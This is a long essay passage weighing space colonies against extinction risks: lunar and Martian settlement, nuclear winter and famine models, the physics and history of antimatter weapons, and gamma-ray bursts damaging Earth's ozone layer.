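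The Moon is a good place to learn how to dig, build and repair, because help from Earth is only days away. But it is worse than Mars in several ways as a home for people who must live without Earth. Its nights last two weeks, and supplying 10 megawatts of power through one would take 13,440 tonnes of batteries, so a city away from the sunlit polar ridges would probably need nuclear reactors. The Moon also has no atmosphere to replenish a settlement's nitrogen, which makes up most of the air people breathe. In Turyshev's example, the homes of 1,000 people hold about 91 tonnes of nitrogen, and the settlement loses about five tonnes a year, mostly through leaks and airlocks. On Mars, pumps could replace this from the thin air outside. Instruments have detected ammonia, which contains nitrogen, near one of the Moon's poles, but no one knows whether there is enough to mine.

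A lunar city would also be easier to supply, so its owners would have less reason to make it independent, and a war on Earth could reach it within a few days. In 2018 Musk preferred Mars as a refuge because it is farther from such a war. His estimate of more than twenty years now puts a Mars city in the late 2040s at the earliest, and that doesn't include the time needed to make it independent of Earth.

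## Nuclear war

Early advocates such as Louis Halle wanted people to live in space mainly because they feared nuclear war. A self-sustaining colony on Mars would very probably survive any war on Earth, but some people on Earth would probably survive it too.

The explosions themselves would not kill everyone. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s, estimates that they could kill hundreds of millions of people and that radioactive fallout would kill about a tenth as many (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026, the announcement of a lecture at Stanford University). Fallout is most dangerous in the first few days. By a standard rule of thumb, its radiation drops to a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. People who spent those two weeks under a thick roof would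 avoid most of the dose, and places far from any target would receive little.

Toon thinks that environmental damage and social breakdown after a nuclear war could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a toll approaching the world's population. Whether nuclear war could cause human extinction therefore depends mainly on the food supply afterwards.

### How burning cities could darken the planet

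A nuclear explosion over a city can ignite things kilometres away, and its blast wave breaks buildings open and starts more fires. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (US National Academies, 2025) describes how these fires can merge into a firestorm if there is enough to burn. The firestorm's heat drives a column of smoke upwards, and how long the soot stays in the air depends largely on how high the column rises. Rain soon washes soot out of the troposphere, the lower layer of the atmosphere where weather happens. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain and its air mixes slowly, so soot can stay there for years.

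Soot can also climb after the fire has gone out, because sunlight heats the black particles and the warmed air around them carries them higher. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) cites a forest fire in British Columbia in August 2017 that put a few hundred thousand tonnes of smoke about 12 km up. The air around the smoke warmed by about 7 °C, and the smoke rose above 20 km within a few weeks.

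Coupe and his co-authors simulated a war in which the United States and Russia use 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, many of them on cities. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a war would send up 180 million tonnes of soot. Coupe's team reduced this to 150 million, mainly to allow for rain, and added it to the model 9 to 14 km above the two countries over one week in May. Within a week, soot had spread through most of the Northern Hemisphere, and after two weeks it was drifting into the Southern. The Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8 °C, compared with about 5 °C below today's level in the last ice age. Much of the Northern Hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. Rainfall dropped by about 30% in the first months, and the soot took about seven years to clear, according to IFLScience.

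An older, coarser model, run in 2007, gave similar results. Its stratospheric soot shrank by a factor of about 2.7 every 4.6 years, leaving a third after five years and a tenth after ten. In the newer model, particles clump together and fall out sooner, but the cooling in the first few years is even greater. Both simulations start with 150 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, so their agreement supports the predicted effects of that much soot, but not the assumption that that much would get there.

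### From cold to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues used climate simulations of this kind to estimate how many people would starve. They modeled how six amounts of soot would affect four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and sea fishing. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, people would eat all the stored food in the first year, and half of the grain now fed to animals would go to people. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 calories a day. The last column below gives the number who would starve.

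| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Warheads on cities | Size of each | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
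| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In that last war, cropland cools by almost 15 °C at worst, and the world's harvest falls by around 90% in the third and fourth years. The calculation uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, of whom about a billion survive even this war.

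Some of Xia's assumptions make the famine worse than it has to be. If people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally worldwide, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The estimate also leaves out some losses. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cites research suggesting that shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could cut production by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. Deeper frost would also probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

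Jehn, who works on emergency food supplies, thinks it is physically possible to feed everyone through a nuclear winter with seaweed, greenhouses, relocated crops and protein from microbes. The difficulty would be getting governments to cooperate. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, exporting countries restricted sales over a far smaller shortage. Many governments would probably do the same after a nuclear war, so famine on roughly the scale Xia estimates seems more likely than a worldwide relief effort.

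### How much of the smoke would rise

The famine estimates depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute that it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan use 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They simulated the fireball's rise, the fire's spread and the climate's response, and found only small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

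The two sides roughly agree on how much soot such a war would make. The Los Alamos team calculated about 4 million tonnes, according to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), close to the 5 million that other groups had assumed. In the Los Alamos simulation, though, most of the soot stayed too low to last. The opposing models also make different assumptions about the kind of fire a bomb would start, as Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*.

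A third group's paper, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), suggests why both results are possible. It modelled individual fires in the same war and fed their soot into a global climate model. Fires in dense city centres cooled the planet by 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect, according to ZME Science. *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (Tarshish and Romps, 2022) found that smoke also needs the heat released by condensing water vapour to reach the stratosphere. The same bomb might therefore do much more damage to the climate on a humid day than on a dry one.

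Evidence from real fires partly supports both sides. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and Carl Sagan warned of a regional version of nuclear winter that could disrupt the Asian monsoon. The smoke blocked 75% to 80% of the sunlight beneath it but rose no higher than about 6 km, and the monsoon was unharmed, according to RIA Novosti's *«Опасения подтверждаются»* (2026). Burning wells are a poor model for a burning city because the fires are spread over a wide area and cannot easily merge into one column.

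The newest evidence comes from Hiroshima. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb, wrote "cloud gone" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion. A cloud must be taller to show above the horizon from farther away, so researchers could use this entry to estimate the height of the smoke. Hindustan Times' *‘Cloud gone’* (2026) reports their estimate as more than 11 km. That is within the range where Coupe and colleagues placed their soot, which makes their starting point more believable. But Hiroshima was a largely wooden city, and the log doesn't show how much soot the smoke contained.

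Even if the Los Alamos team is right about the physics, a large war could probably still cause a global famine. If only a tenth of the estimated 180 million tonnes of soot stayed aloft, that would be 18 million tonnes, slightly more than in the case where Xia and her colleagues found 926 million people without food. If only a fiftieth stayed aloft, the amount would be below the smallest case in the table. The evidence does not yet rule out either share.

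### Where the official reviews stand

The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not say which group was right. It judged that the greatest uncertainties were how city fires and people would behave. It also thought that a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and proposed 2,000 warheads for future studies of a large war. If each warhead produced as much soot as Coupe and colleagues assumed, 2,000 would produce about 82 million tonnes before rain removed any. The committee mainly recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

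Jehn makes the same request, because much of the research on nuclear winter relies on the same few simulations. He adds that independent researchers cannot easily check the Los Alamos work, since its data and code are hard to obtain. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists' views have long tended to divide by employer, with university researchers mostly expecting severe cooling and researchers at the weapons laboratories mostly doubting it. Wagman and his co-authors are a partial exception, since they worked at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. These affiliations are a reason to check the work carefully, but they don't show which side is right about how high smoke rises.

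The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 experts, which will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that the panel's deputy chair, Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings, hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". None of the published modelling has projected human extinction.

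Other research from 2026 describes further harms that don't make extinction much more likely. At a June workshop described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), speakers presented models in which staple crops in the Nordic countries fail almost completely for up to five years. A war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia, according to research described in Le Page's *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (2026). The extra ultraviolet light would kill far fewer people than the famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that it would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

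### Would anyone survive?

A nuclear war would cause extinction only if it left no group anywhere able to feed itself and raise children. Even Xia's worst case falls far short of that, and some countries do much better than average. Once trade stopped, about half of Australia's calories would come from wheat, and in the crop model its wheat yields fall only a little or even rise because the cooler weather suits the crop. New Zealand also does better than most, and more than 30 million people live in the two countries. Australia hosts American military bases and might be a target, and both countries would probably face many refugees and shortages of imported fuel. These problems could cause terrible hardship, but it is hard to see how they would kill everyone.

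The sea would still produce food. Wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat today, but that is enough to feed about 50 million people on rations of 1,911 calories a day. Xia and her colleagues project that plant growth in the ocean would fall by 37% in the worst case. If the catch fell by the same proportion, it could still feed about 30 million people, provided crews had boats and fuel.

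Stored food also lasts much longer when fewer people are eating it. Jehn cites an estimate that the world has about nine months' supply in store. That would be 75 years' supply for 1% of the present population. Most of it would spoil long before then, and people who later starved would already have eaten much of the rest. But a village beside a full grain silo could have several years to learn to farm in the cold.

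The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago gives a rough idea of how much worse things can get. It put tens of billions of tonnes of soot into the air, at least a hundred times as much as Coupe and colleagues assumed for a nuclear war, and about a quarter of known species survived. People need more food than most of the animals that lived through it, but they can store grain, burn wood, sew warm clothes and sail to somewhere better.

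In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She thought extinction within a few decades was very unlikely, even if a nuclear winter had killed 90% of people, because survivors would be widely scattered and each group would have to die out separately. This is a judgement, since nobody has data on such a collapse, but the figures for food support it.

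### How extinction could still follow

Survivors might never rebuild, and a disaster that a modern society could have prevented might later kill them. By the figures Ćirković uses, asteroids and the largest volcanic eruptions together have about a 3 in 100 million chance of causing human extinction in any year. If humanity spent 10,000 years unable to deflect asteroids or store food on a large scale, the added risk of extinction would be about 1 in 3,000. A permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe even if extinction came much later.

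A second catastrophe soon after a nuclear war is a more urgent danger. Governments that were losing the war might also use biological weapons, and laboratories without power or guards might accidentally release dangerous microbes. Any epidemic would kill more people if they were hungry and had no hospitals or vaccines. But the end of air travel would slow its spread, and islands that had closed their ports to refugees might escape it. The combination is most threatening if somebody designed the disease to spread widely and kill almost everyone it infected, though such a disease might cause extinction even without a war.

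The models could also underestimate the effects of a war. Most simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, and the National Academies committee mentions that spreading ice, which reflects sunlight, could prolong the cold into a lasting ice age. The table describes wars with today's weapons or fewer, but arsenals may grow. Ross notes that essentially all the nuclear powers are expanding or modernising their stockpiles. A war in 2080 with several times as many warheads might make more soot, although attackers would soon run out of large cities to burn.

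Taken together, these possibilities make extinction from nuclear war unlikely but not negligible. Any exact probability would be a guess.

### What the war would do to a colony

Soot, fallout and cooling spread through Earth's atmosphere, so none would reach the Moon or Mars. An outpost that relied on cargo from Earth would still be in great danger. The United States, Russia and China own most of the world's large launch sites, and some of these are also military bases that an enemy would want to destroy early in a war. Their destruction would leave the outpost without cargo.

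A Moon base that belonged to one of the warring states might be a target, because it could track satellites or relay messages and destroying it would humiliate its owner. Ordinary nuclear missiles could not reach it, since they fly at about 7 km per second and a spacecraft needs about 11 to get to the Moon. An attacker would have to put a warhead on a space rocket, and most space rockets might burn on their launch pads in the first hours of a war. An attack prepared in advance, from a spacecraft already in orbit, would be harder to escape. If the base still depended on Earth, an enemy could do nearly as much damage by destroying its control centres on the ground, which would be much easier to hit.

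A self-sustaining colony on Mars would face few of these problems, since it would need no cargo and warheads would take months to reach it. Its chance of surviving a nuclear war might be 90% or more. Even so, it might change the chance of extinction very little. For illustration, if there is a 20% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, and such a war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually killing everyone on Earth, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.02%. A colony with a 90% chance of surviving a war that killed everyone on Earth would lower that figure by 0.018 percentage points.

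A treaty that lowered the chance of the war from 20% to 18% would reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.002 percentage points, far less than the colony would. But if the war killed 5.7 billion people, as in Xia's worst case, the treaty would save 114 million lives on average, while the colony would save none. People who care only about extinction could still prefer the colony if the two cost the same. In practice, a treaty would be far cheaper and could take effect before Mars had its own industry.

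The comparison depends heavily on the guess of 1 in 1,000. If the true figure were 1 in 20, the colony would lower the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, which would be a strong reason to build it. Advocates who rely on nuclear war therefore need to argue that it would probably kill everyone, including people in countries as remote as New Zealand.

### Helping the survivors on Earth

A colony could do more good by helping survivors recover than by replacing them. It could send little food, because a spacecraft carrying 100 tonnes of dried rations would feed only about 550 people for a year and would take at least six months to arrive. Small, valuable cargoes would make more sense, such as seeds, medicines and machine parts that survivors could no longer make. The colony would need ships that could land on Earth, and the crews might have no way back.

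Information would be easier to send. Colonists could tell survivors which regions were warming first, how to grow mushrooms on dead trees or how to restart a power station. Unlike Musk's archive on the Moon, they could also answer questions. They might also take over communication satellites orbiting Earth, which could reach small dishes on the ground and let scattered groups talk to each other. These satellites last only about 15 years, and the dishes would break too, so the help would be most useful in the first decade.

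How much the colony could help would depend on who survived on Earth. If Australia and New Zealand still had working universities, engineers and libraries, they could teach other survivors themselves, and the colony would add little. If every industrial country had collapsed and the remaining people were farmers with a few old radios, the colony's help could be decisive.

If no one on Earth survived, the colonists could resettle it once the soot had cleared, perhaps within ten to fifteen years. But people born on Mars would weigh more than two and a half times as much on Earth, and nobody knows whether their hearts and bones could withstand the load. Colonists who wanted their children to be able to return would have another reason to raise them in rotating buildings.

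## Antimatter weapons

Antimatter would make the most powerful explosive for its weight that physics allows. But the one laboratory that makes antiprotons slow enough to store would need far longer than the age of the universe to make enough for a bomb. Hydrogen bombs can already destroy any city on Earth, so antimatter would add little to the danger of an ordinary war. Antimatter is relevant to the argument about colonies because a society that could make it in bulk could also reach and destroy settlements on other worlds.

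### What annihilation releases

Every kind of particle has an antiparticle with the same mass. The proton's is the antiproton and the electron's is the positron, and each has the opposite charge to its partner. When a particle meets its antiparticle, the two annihilate, and Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the energy. If a kilogram of antimatter meets a kilogram of ordinary matter, two kilograms disappear:

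E = 2 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ J

That is 43 megatons of TNT, nearly 3,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Nuclear reactions turn only a small part of their fuel into energy:

| Fuel, fully used | Share of mass that becomes energy | Explosive energy per kilogram of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium or plutonium (fission) | 0.09% | about 19 kilotons |
| Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen (fusion) | 0.4% | about 80 kilotons |
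| Matter and antimatter in equal parts | 100% | about 21.5 megatons |

Gsponer and Hurni, two Swiss-based physicists who have warned of antimatter weapons since the 1980s, write in *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)* that antimatter releases roughly 300 times as much energy per unit mass as either fission or fusion. That figure is about right for fusion but too low for fission. They also point out that antimatter needs no trigger. A fission bomb needs a critical mass and a fusion bomb needs enormous heat, but antimatter annihilates as soon as it touches ordinary matter.

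A real weapon would deliver less than 43 megatons per kilogram. Positrons and electrons turn into gamma rays, which matter can absorb. Antiprotons and protons turn mostly into short-lived particles called pions. When pions decay, much of their energy goes to neutrinos, which pass through almost everything and do no damage. In empty space, neutrinos would carry off about half of the total energy. Dense material around the explosion would reduce this loss by stopping some of the pions before they decay.

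### Making it

CERN's *The Antiproton Decelerator* describes how the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva makes antiprotons. A beam of protons hits a block of metal, and some of the collision energy turns into new particles, including antiprotons. The antiprotons fly off at many speeds and angles. Magnets gather some of them into a ring, where electric fields slow them to about a tenth of the speed of light. A second ring cuts their energy by another factor of 50.

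According to CERN's *Antimatter*, the laboratory's Antimatter Factory delivers about 400 million antiprotons an hour, of which the experiments capture about a tenth. In a year of continuous running, it would deliver 3.5 trillion antiprotons, weighing about six trillionths of a gram. CERN puts their energy at about 500 joules. Including the matter they would destroy, the total is about 1,000 joules, which an electric kettle uses in half a second.

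At that rate, making a gram would take 170 billion years, or 12 times the age of the universe. An older CERN page gives about a billion years, probably because it counts every antiproton created at the target, most of which escape. Thieves in Dan Brown's novel *Angels & Demons* steal a quarter of a gram from CERN, but that page puts everything the laboratory had ever made at under ten billionths of a gram.

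It also estimates that making antimatter takes about a billion times more energy than the antimatter's mass contains. At that rate, making one gram would take 25 million billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 800 years of the world's present electricity production. That gram would explode with the force of about three Hiroshima bombs.

CERN built its machines to study antiprotons, so a factory designed to stockpile them could be much more efficient. According to Gsponer and Hurni's figures, each proton in the most efficient version of CERN's method hits the target with 120 GeV (billion electronvolts, a unit of energy), and fewer than one collision in 30 makes an antiproton. Each antiproton therefore takes at least 3,600 GeV to make, about 3,800 times the 0.94 GeV in its own mass. A factory that collected every antiproton could in principle be about 250,000 times as efficient as CERN, but would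 still waste more than 99.9% of the energy. Colliding two beams head-on might waste less.

### Storing and moving it

Physicists hold antiprotons in a Penning trap, in which a magnetic field keeps the particles away from the side walls and an electric field keeps them from escaping at the ends. The trap must be almost perfectly empty, because any gas molecule can annihilate an antiproton. Christian Smorra, who leads CERN's project to move antiprotons by road, said in an interview that an antiproton would last about a second in a standard vacuum chamber, and that surviving for several months takes a pressure ten million times lower (Duncombe 2026, *What the truck*). The best traps have kept antiprotons for more than a year.

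Larger amounts are much harder to hold, because antiprotons repel one another. The biggest traps hold about a billion antiprotons, so holding a gram would take some 600 trillion traps. A single giant trap would not solve the problem, because squeezing a gram of antiprotons into a sphere one metre in radius would take over 200,000 times as much energy as they would release by annihilating.

A weapon would therefore need antimatter with no overall charge, such as antihydrogen, in which a positron orbits an antiproton. CERN can hold antihydrogen atoms for up to 100 hours in specially shaped magnetic fields, but present technology could hold only about 100,000 of them. Gsponer and Hurni describe two ideas for storing more, though nobody has made either work. One is to freeze antihydrogen into pellets and float them away from the container's walls, and the other is to find a solid in which antiprotons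 could sit without annihilating.

On 24 March 2026, CERN moved trapped antiprotons by road for the first time, carrying 92 of them in a one-tonne trap. Prisma++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026) reports that the truck drove about eight kilometres around the site in half an hour without losing one, and that the team then kept them for more than a month. The physicists want to measure antiprotons far from CERN's machines, whose magnetic fields disturb the results. Their next goal is a ten-hour drive to Düsseldorf, but according to a CERN newsletter, the trap could run on its own for only four hours, and its superconducting magnet must stay below 8.2 degrees above absolute zero throughout. If the trap failed on the road, the antiprotons would release about a ten-thousandth of the energy used to press a computer key once.

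Gsponer and Hurni quote a 1985 talk in which Robert Klapisch, then CERN's director of research, expected that within three or four years the laboratory could supply a bottle of 100 million to a billion antiprotons for a truck to carry. CERN first moved antiprotons by truck 41 years later, and the load was 92 antiprotons. Klapisch also refused to rule out a trillionfold increase in production and storage within two or three decades, but nothing close to that has happened. Nobody can currently make antiprotons for bottling, because CERN shut down its Antimatter Factory for upgrades on 31 August 2026. Its machines will restart in stages from 2028.

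### Military interest

Speculation about antimatter bombs began before physicists at Berkeley first produced antiprotons in 1955. In February 1946 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* mentioned Soviet newspaper reports that a new particle in cosmic rays offered another way to make atomic bombs, but the particle's discovery turned out to be doubtful. By 1950 researchers were studying whether antimatter could ignite fusion fuel. Weapon designers used a fission bomb to ignite it instead.

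Interest revived in the 1980s, when the US Air Force paid RAND to study the subject. *Concepts, Problems, and Opportunities for Use of Annihilation Energy* (Augenstein, 1985) reviewed the difficulties of making and storing antimatter and proposed a research programme to find out whether any use was feasible. Gsponer and Hurni report that the possible uses included rocket fuel, compact power supplies, beam weapons and classified "special weapons roles". The Air Force's rocket laboratory also published *Antiproton Annihilation Propulsion* (Forward, 1985), on using antiprotons to drive spacecraft.

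Gsponer and Hurni were more concerned about antimatter as a trigger than as the main explosive. They calculated that about a microgram could replace the plutonium in a hydrogen bomb, because the fusion fuel would supply most of the energy. But CERN would need about 170,000 years to deliver a microgram at its present rate. A factory making one trigger a day would have needed a million times CERN's output in the 1980s.

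They feared that such bombs would escape arms control, since the treaties then in force dealt with fission devices and materials, and that countries could build them freely and place them anywhere, including in space. The claim about space goes too far, because the Outer Space Treaty bans all weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and an antimatter-triggered hydrogen bomb would surely count as one. But the treaty does not ban fuel depots, and antimatter meant for rockets could also serve as a weapon.

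The best-documented later programme concerned positrons. In the *San Francisco Chronicle* article *Air Force pursuing antimatter weapons*, Davidson (2004) reported that the Air Force had given one small company $3.7 million to find ways of storing them. Officials stopped employees from discussing the work after the newspaper began asking about it. Kenneth Edwards, who led the Air Force team, had advertised positron weapons as leaving no nuclear residue. The historian George Dyson replied that clean weapons were more dangerous than dirty ones because governments would be more willing to use them, though he thought positron weapons were a long way off.

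Kelvin Lynn, a physicist whose positron accelerator interested the Air Force, hoped antimatter would one day power spacecraft. He told Davidson that "we need to get off this planet" because he was afraid people would destroy it.

According to an archived CERN page, physicists have long known that an antimatter bomb "cannot be realized in practice". That is a fair judgement of any bomb built with known methods this century. It is less certain over the much longer periods that advocates of space settlement have in mind, because the obstacles are energy, efficiency and storage, and no law of physics forbids the weapon.

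### Matching the impact that killed the dinosaurs

The Chicxulub impact is a natural comparison for estimating how much antimatter could threaten everyone on Earth. Arbic, Johnson and Titov (2024), in *The tsunami triggered by the Chicxulub impact*, put its energy at 3 × 10²³ joules. A kilogram of antimatter releases 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules when it annihilates with a kilogram of matter, so matching the impact would take about 1,700 tonnes. As frozen antihydrogen, that would fill about eight Olympic swimming pools.

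The energy of the Chicxulub impact is uncertain. In *A steeply-inclined trajectory for the Chicxulub impact*, Collins, Patel and colleagues (2020) simulated a body 17 km wide arriving at 12 km per second. Its energy would be about 5 × 10²³ joules, and matching that would take 2,700 tonnes of antimatter. *Assessments of the energy, mass and size of the Chicxulub Impactor* (2014) includes models that reach almost 10²⁵ joules, or more than 50,000 tonnes. The rest of this section uses the lower figure.

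Antimatter can only store energy that comes from another source. Making a kilogram of antimatter also creates a kilogram of ordinary matter, so even a perfectly efficient machine would use as much energy as the weapon later released. The world generates about 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules of electricity a year, so 3 × 10²³ joules is about 2,700 years' supply. Sunlight falling on Earth carries 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules every second and would deliver the same amount in about 20 days.

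Those figures assume perfect conversion. If each antiproton cost 3,800 times the energy of its mass, making the 1,700 tonnes would take all the sunlight falling on Earth for about a century. At CERN's estimate of its own efficiency, it would take the Sun's entire output for more than four days.

| Efficiency | Energy needed for 1,700 tonnes |
|---|---|
| Perfect conversion | 2,700 years of world electricity, or 20 days of the sunlight reaching Earth |
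| Best case for CERN's method | 5 million years of world electricity, or a century of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| CERN's own estimate of its efficiency | more than four days of the Sun's entire output |

An antimatter explosion high above the ground would do less harm than the asteroid did, even with the same energy. The asteroid did much of its damage by throwing rock, sulphur and soot into the air, and the explosion would throw up much less. An attacker could make up for this by dividing the antimatter among many weapons. The same energy would supply 72 million one-megaton explosions, or one for every two square kilometres of land.

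Far smaller amounts would still be terrible. About ten kilograms of antimatter could match the combined yield of the 4,400 warheads in Coupe and colleagues' simulation of a nuclear war, which is 440 megatons. But making ten kilograms by the best version of CERN's method would use about 30 years of the world's electricity, and the governments that might want it already have nuclear warheads.

### Who could make so much

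Researchers have written very little about antimatter and human extinction. Gsponer and Hurni write about arms control, and the Air Force studies cover engineering. The argument below is therefore inferred from the energy figures, and no source makes it directly.

A society able to make 1,700 tonnes of antimatter would probably already have heavy industry in space, mainly because of the waste heat. If people made the antimatter on Earth over a thousand years, using the best version of CERN's method, the heat would equal about a tenth of the sunlight Earth receives and would warm the planet roughly ten times as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. They would have to put the factories in space, where collectors could also gather sunlight without taking it from farms and forests.

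This would not follow if somebody found a nearly perfect way to make antimatter, but no known method comes close. If production were spread over a thousand years, a perfect process would need only about half the power humanity uses today, and people could run it on Earth.

If the inference is right, nobody could threaten all of Earth with antimatter until large numbers of people or machines were working beyond it. Some settlements might run antimatter factories or guard stockpiles, which would make them early targets in a war. Others would probably use antimatter as fuel. Carlo Rubbia, later CERN's director-general, calculated in 1985 that a milligram could power a round trip to Mars. Antimatter stored nearby could therefore endanger a colony founded to escape Earth's dangers.

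### Which uses a colony would survive

A war fought only on Earth would leave a self-sustaining colony on Mars unharmed, because the soot would stay behind, as it would after a nuclear war. Direct radiation would not be a serious threat either. If an explosion releases energy E in all directions, the fluence, meaning the radiation energy that arrives on each square metre, at distance d is

F = E / (4πd²)

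If all 3 × 10²³ joules left as gamma rays and nothing absorbed them on the way, the fluence at Mars's closest approach, 54.6 million km, would be about 8 joules per square metre. A person in the open would receive roughly 20 millisieverts, about as much as cosmic rays normally deliver there in a month.

On the Moon, 384,000 km away, the fluence would be about 160,000 joules per square metre, enough to give anyone outside many times a fatal dose. People under four metres of soil would still be safe. These figures apply to an explosion in space near Earth, because the air would absorb most of the gamma rays from one on the ground.

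A colony could survive an accident at an antimatter store, provided the store is not its own. Accidents would be a greater worry with antimatter than with nuclear warheads, because a warhead that loses power stays inert, while an antimatter store explodes if its magnets or cooling fail for long enough. A sensible society would keep its antimatter in many small, widely separated stores. A colony that lived beside its fuel could be destroyed by a single failure, and shared control software could cause stores on both planets to fail together.

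Few colonies would survive a campaign aimed at every settlement. One kilogram of antimatter would release 43 megatons, enough to destroy almost any small colony, so an attacker with 1,700 tonnes could hit a thousand settlements using less than 0.1% of it. Hydrogen bombs could do the same, but antimatter could make the attack faster. At perfect efficiency, 25 grams would hold enough energy to push a one-tonne object to 1% of the speed of light. A Mars colony that might otherwise have months of warning would then have less than a day. The object would need no warhead, because its kinetic energy would be about a megaton.

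Engines would fall well short of perfect efficiency, so the actual warning time would probably be longer. A colony that made antimatter could also threaten to retaliate, which might deter a government but not a group that wanted everyone dead.

If antimatter weapons killed everyone on Earth, the colony's chance of surviving would therefore be lower than its distance suggests. Nuclear winter could starve people whom nobody meant to kill, but killing everyone on Earth with antimatter would take a vast stock and years of effort that no ordinary war aim would justify. An attacker who did so would probably intend to leave no survivors, including in the colony. For illustration, suppose a colony has a 90% chance of surviving a war confined to Earth and a 10% chance of surviving a campaign against every settlement. If half of the cases in which everyone on Earth dies are such campaigns, the colony's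 overall chance is 50%. If 90% are, it is 18%.

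## Gamma-ray bursts

A gamma-ray burst from a distant star would reach Earth, the Moon and Mars together, whereas an attacker with antimatter would have to send a separate weapon to each settlement. Astronomers discovered bursts after the American Vela satellites, which were watching for secret nuclear tests, recorded one by accident in 1967. Bursts strong enough to harm life on Earth are very rare. They would threaten a colony differently, because colonists would have no thick atmosphere above them.

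### What produces a burst

Astronomers classify bursts as long or short, with the dividing line at about two seconds. Long bursts come from the collapse of massive, fast-spinning stars, most of them more than 40 times as heavy as the Sun, according to *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026). When such a star runs out of nuclear fuel, its core collapses and usually forms a black hole. Short bursts come from the merger of two neutron stars, the small, extremely dense remains of exploded stars, though a few bursts don't fit this pattern of long and short.

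In both cases, matter swirling around the newly formed object drives out two narrow jets in opposite directions, at more than 99.999% of the speed of light. Shocks inside the jets accelerate particles, which give off gamma rays. Because the jets move so fast, nearly all the radiation travels in the direction of the jets.

Finke and Razzaque (2024), in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, take 6° as the typical angle between a jet's centre line and its edge. For an angle θ, a burst's two jets together cover a fraction 1 − cos θ of the sky, which is about 0.55% for 6°, so a planet lies in the path of about one burst in 180. But the jets also concentrate the burst's energy about 180 times more than if it spread in every direction, so a burst can do damage from thousands of light-years away.

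### How a distant burst would harm Earth

About ten tonnes of air lie above each square metre of Earth's surface, so almost no gamma rays would reach the ground. The danger comes from their effect on the air. *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth* (Thomas, Melott and colleagues, 2005) describes the most detailed calculations, which simulate a ten-second burst 6,500 light-years away. The team thought that the nearest burst to point at Earth in the past billion years had probably been at about that distance. The simulated burst would deliver 100 kilojoules per square metre, roughly what the noon Sun delivers in 100 seconds.

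The gamma rays would deposit most of their energy about 33 km up, near the densest part of the ozone layer, where they would start a chain of reactions:

1. The radiation splits nitrogen molecules into single atoms.
2. A nitrogen atom reacts with oxygen to make nitric oxide: N + O₂ → NO + O.
3. Nitric oxide destroys an ozone molecule: NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂.
4. Nitrogen dioxide meets a loose oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide: NO₂ + O → NO + O₂.

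The nitric oxide is then free to destroy more ozone. In the model, every 35 electronvolts of absorbed energy produce 1.25 molecules of nitrogen compounds. Spread over the whole planet, that makes roughly one molecule for every 14 molecules of ozone. If each destroyed only one ozone molecule, the world would lose about 7% of its ozone. In the simulations it lost up to 38%, because the same molecules destroyed ozone repeatedly.

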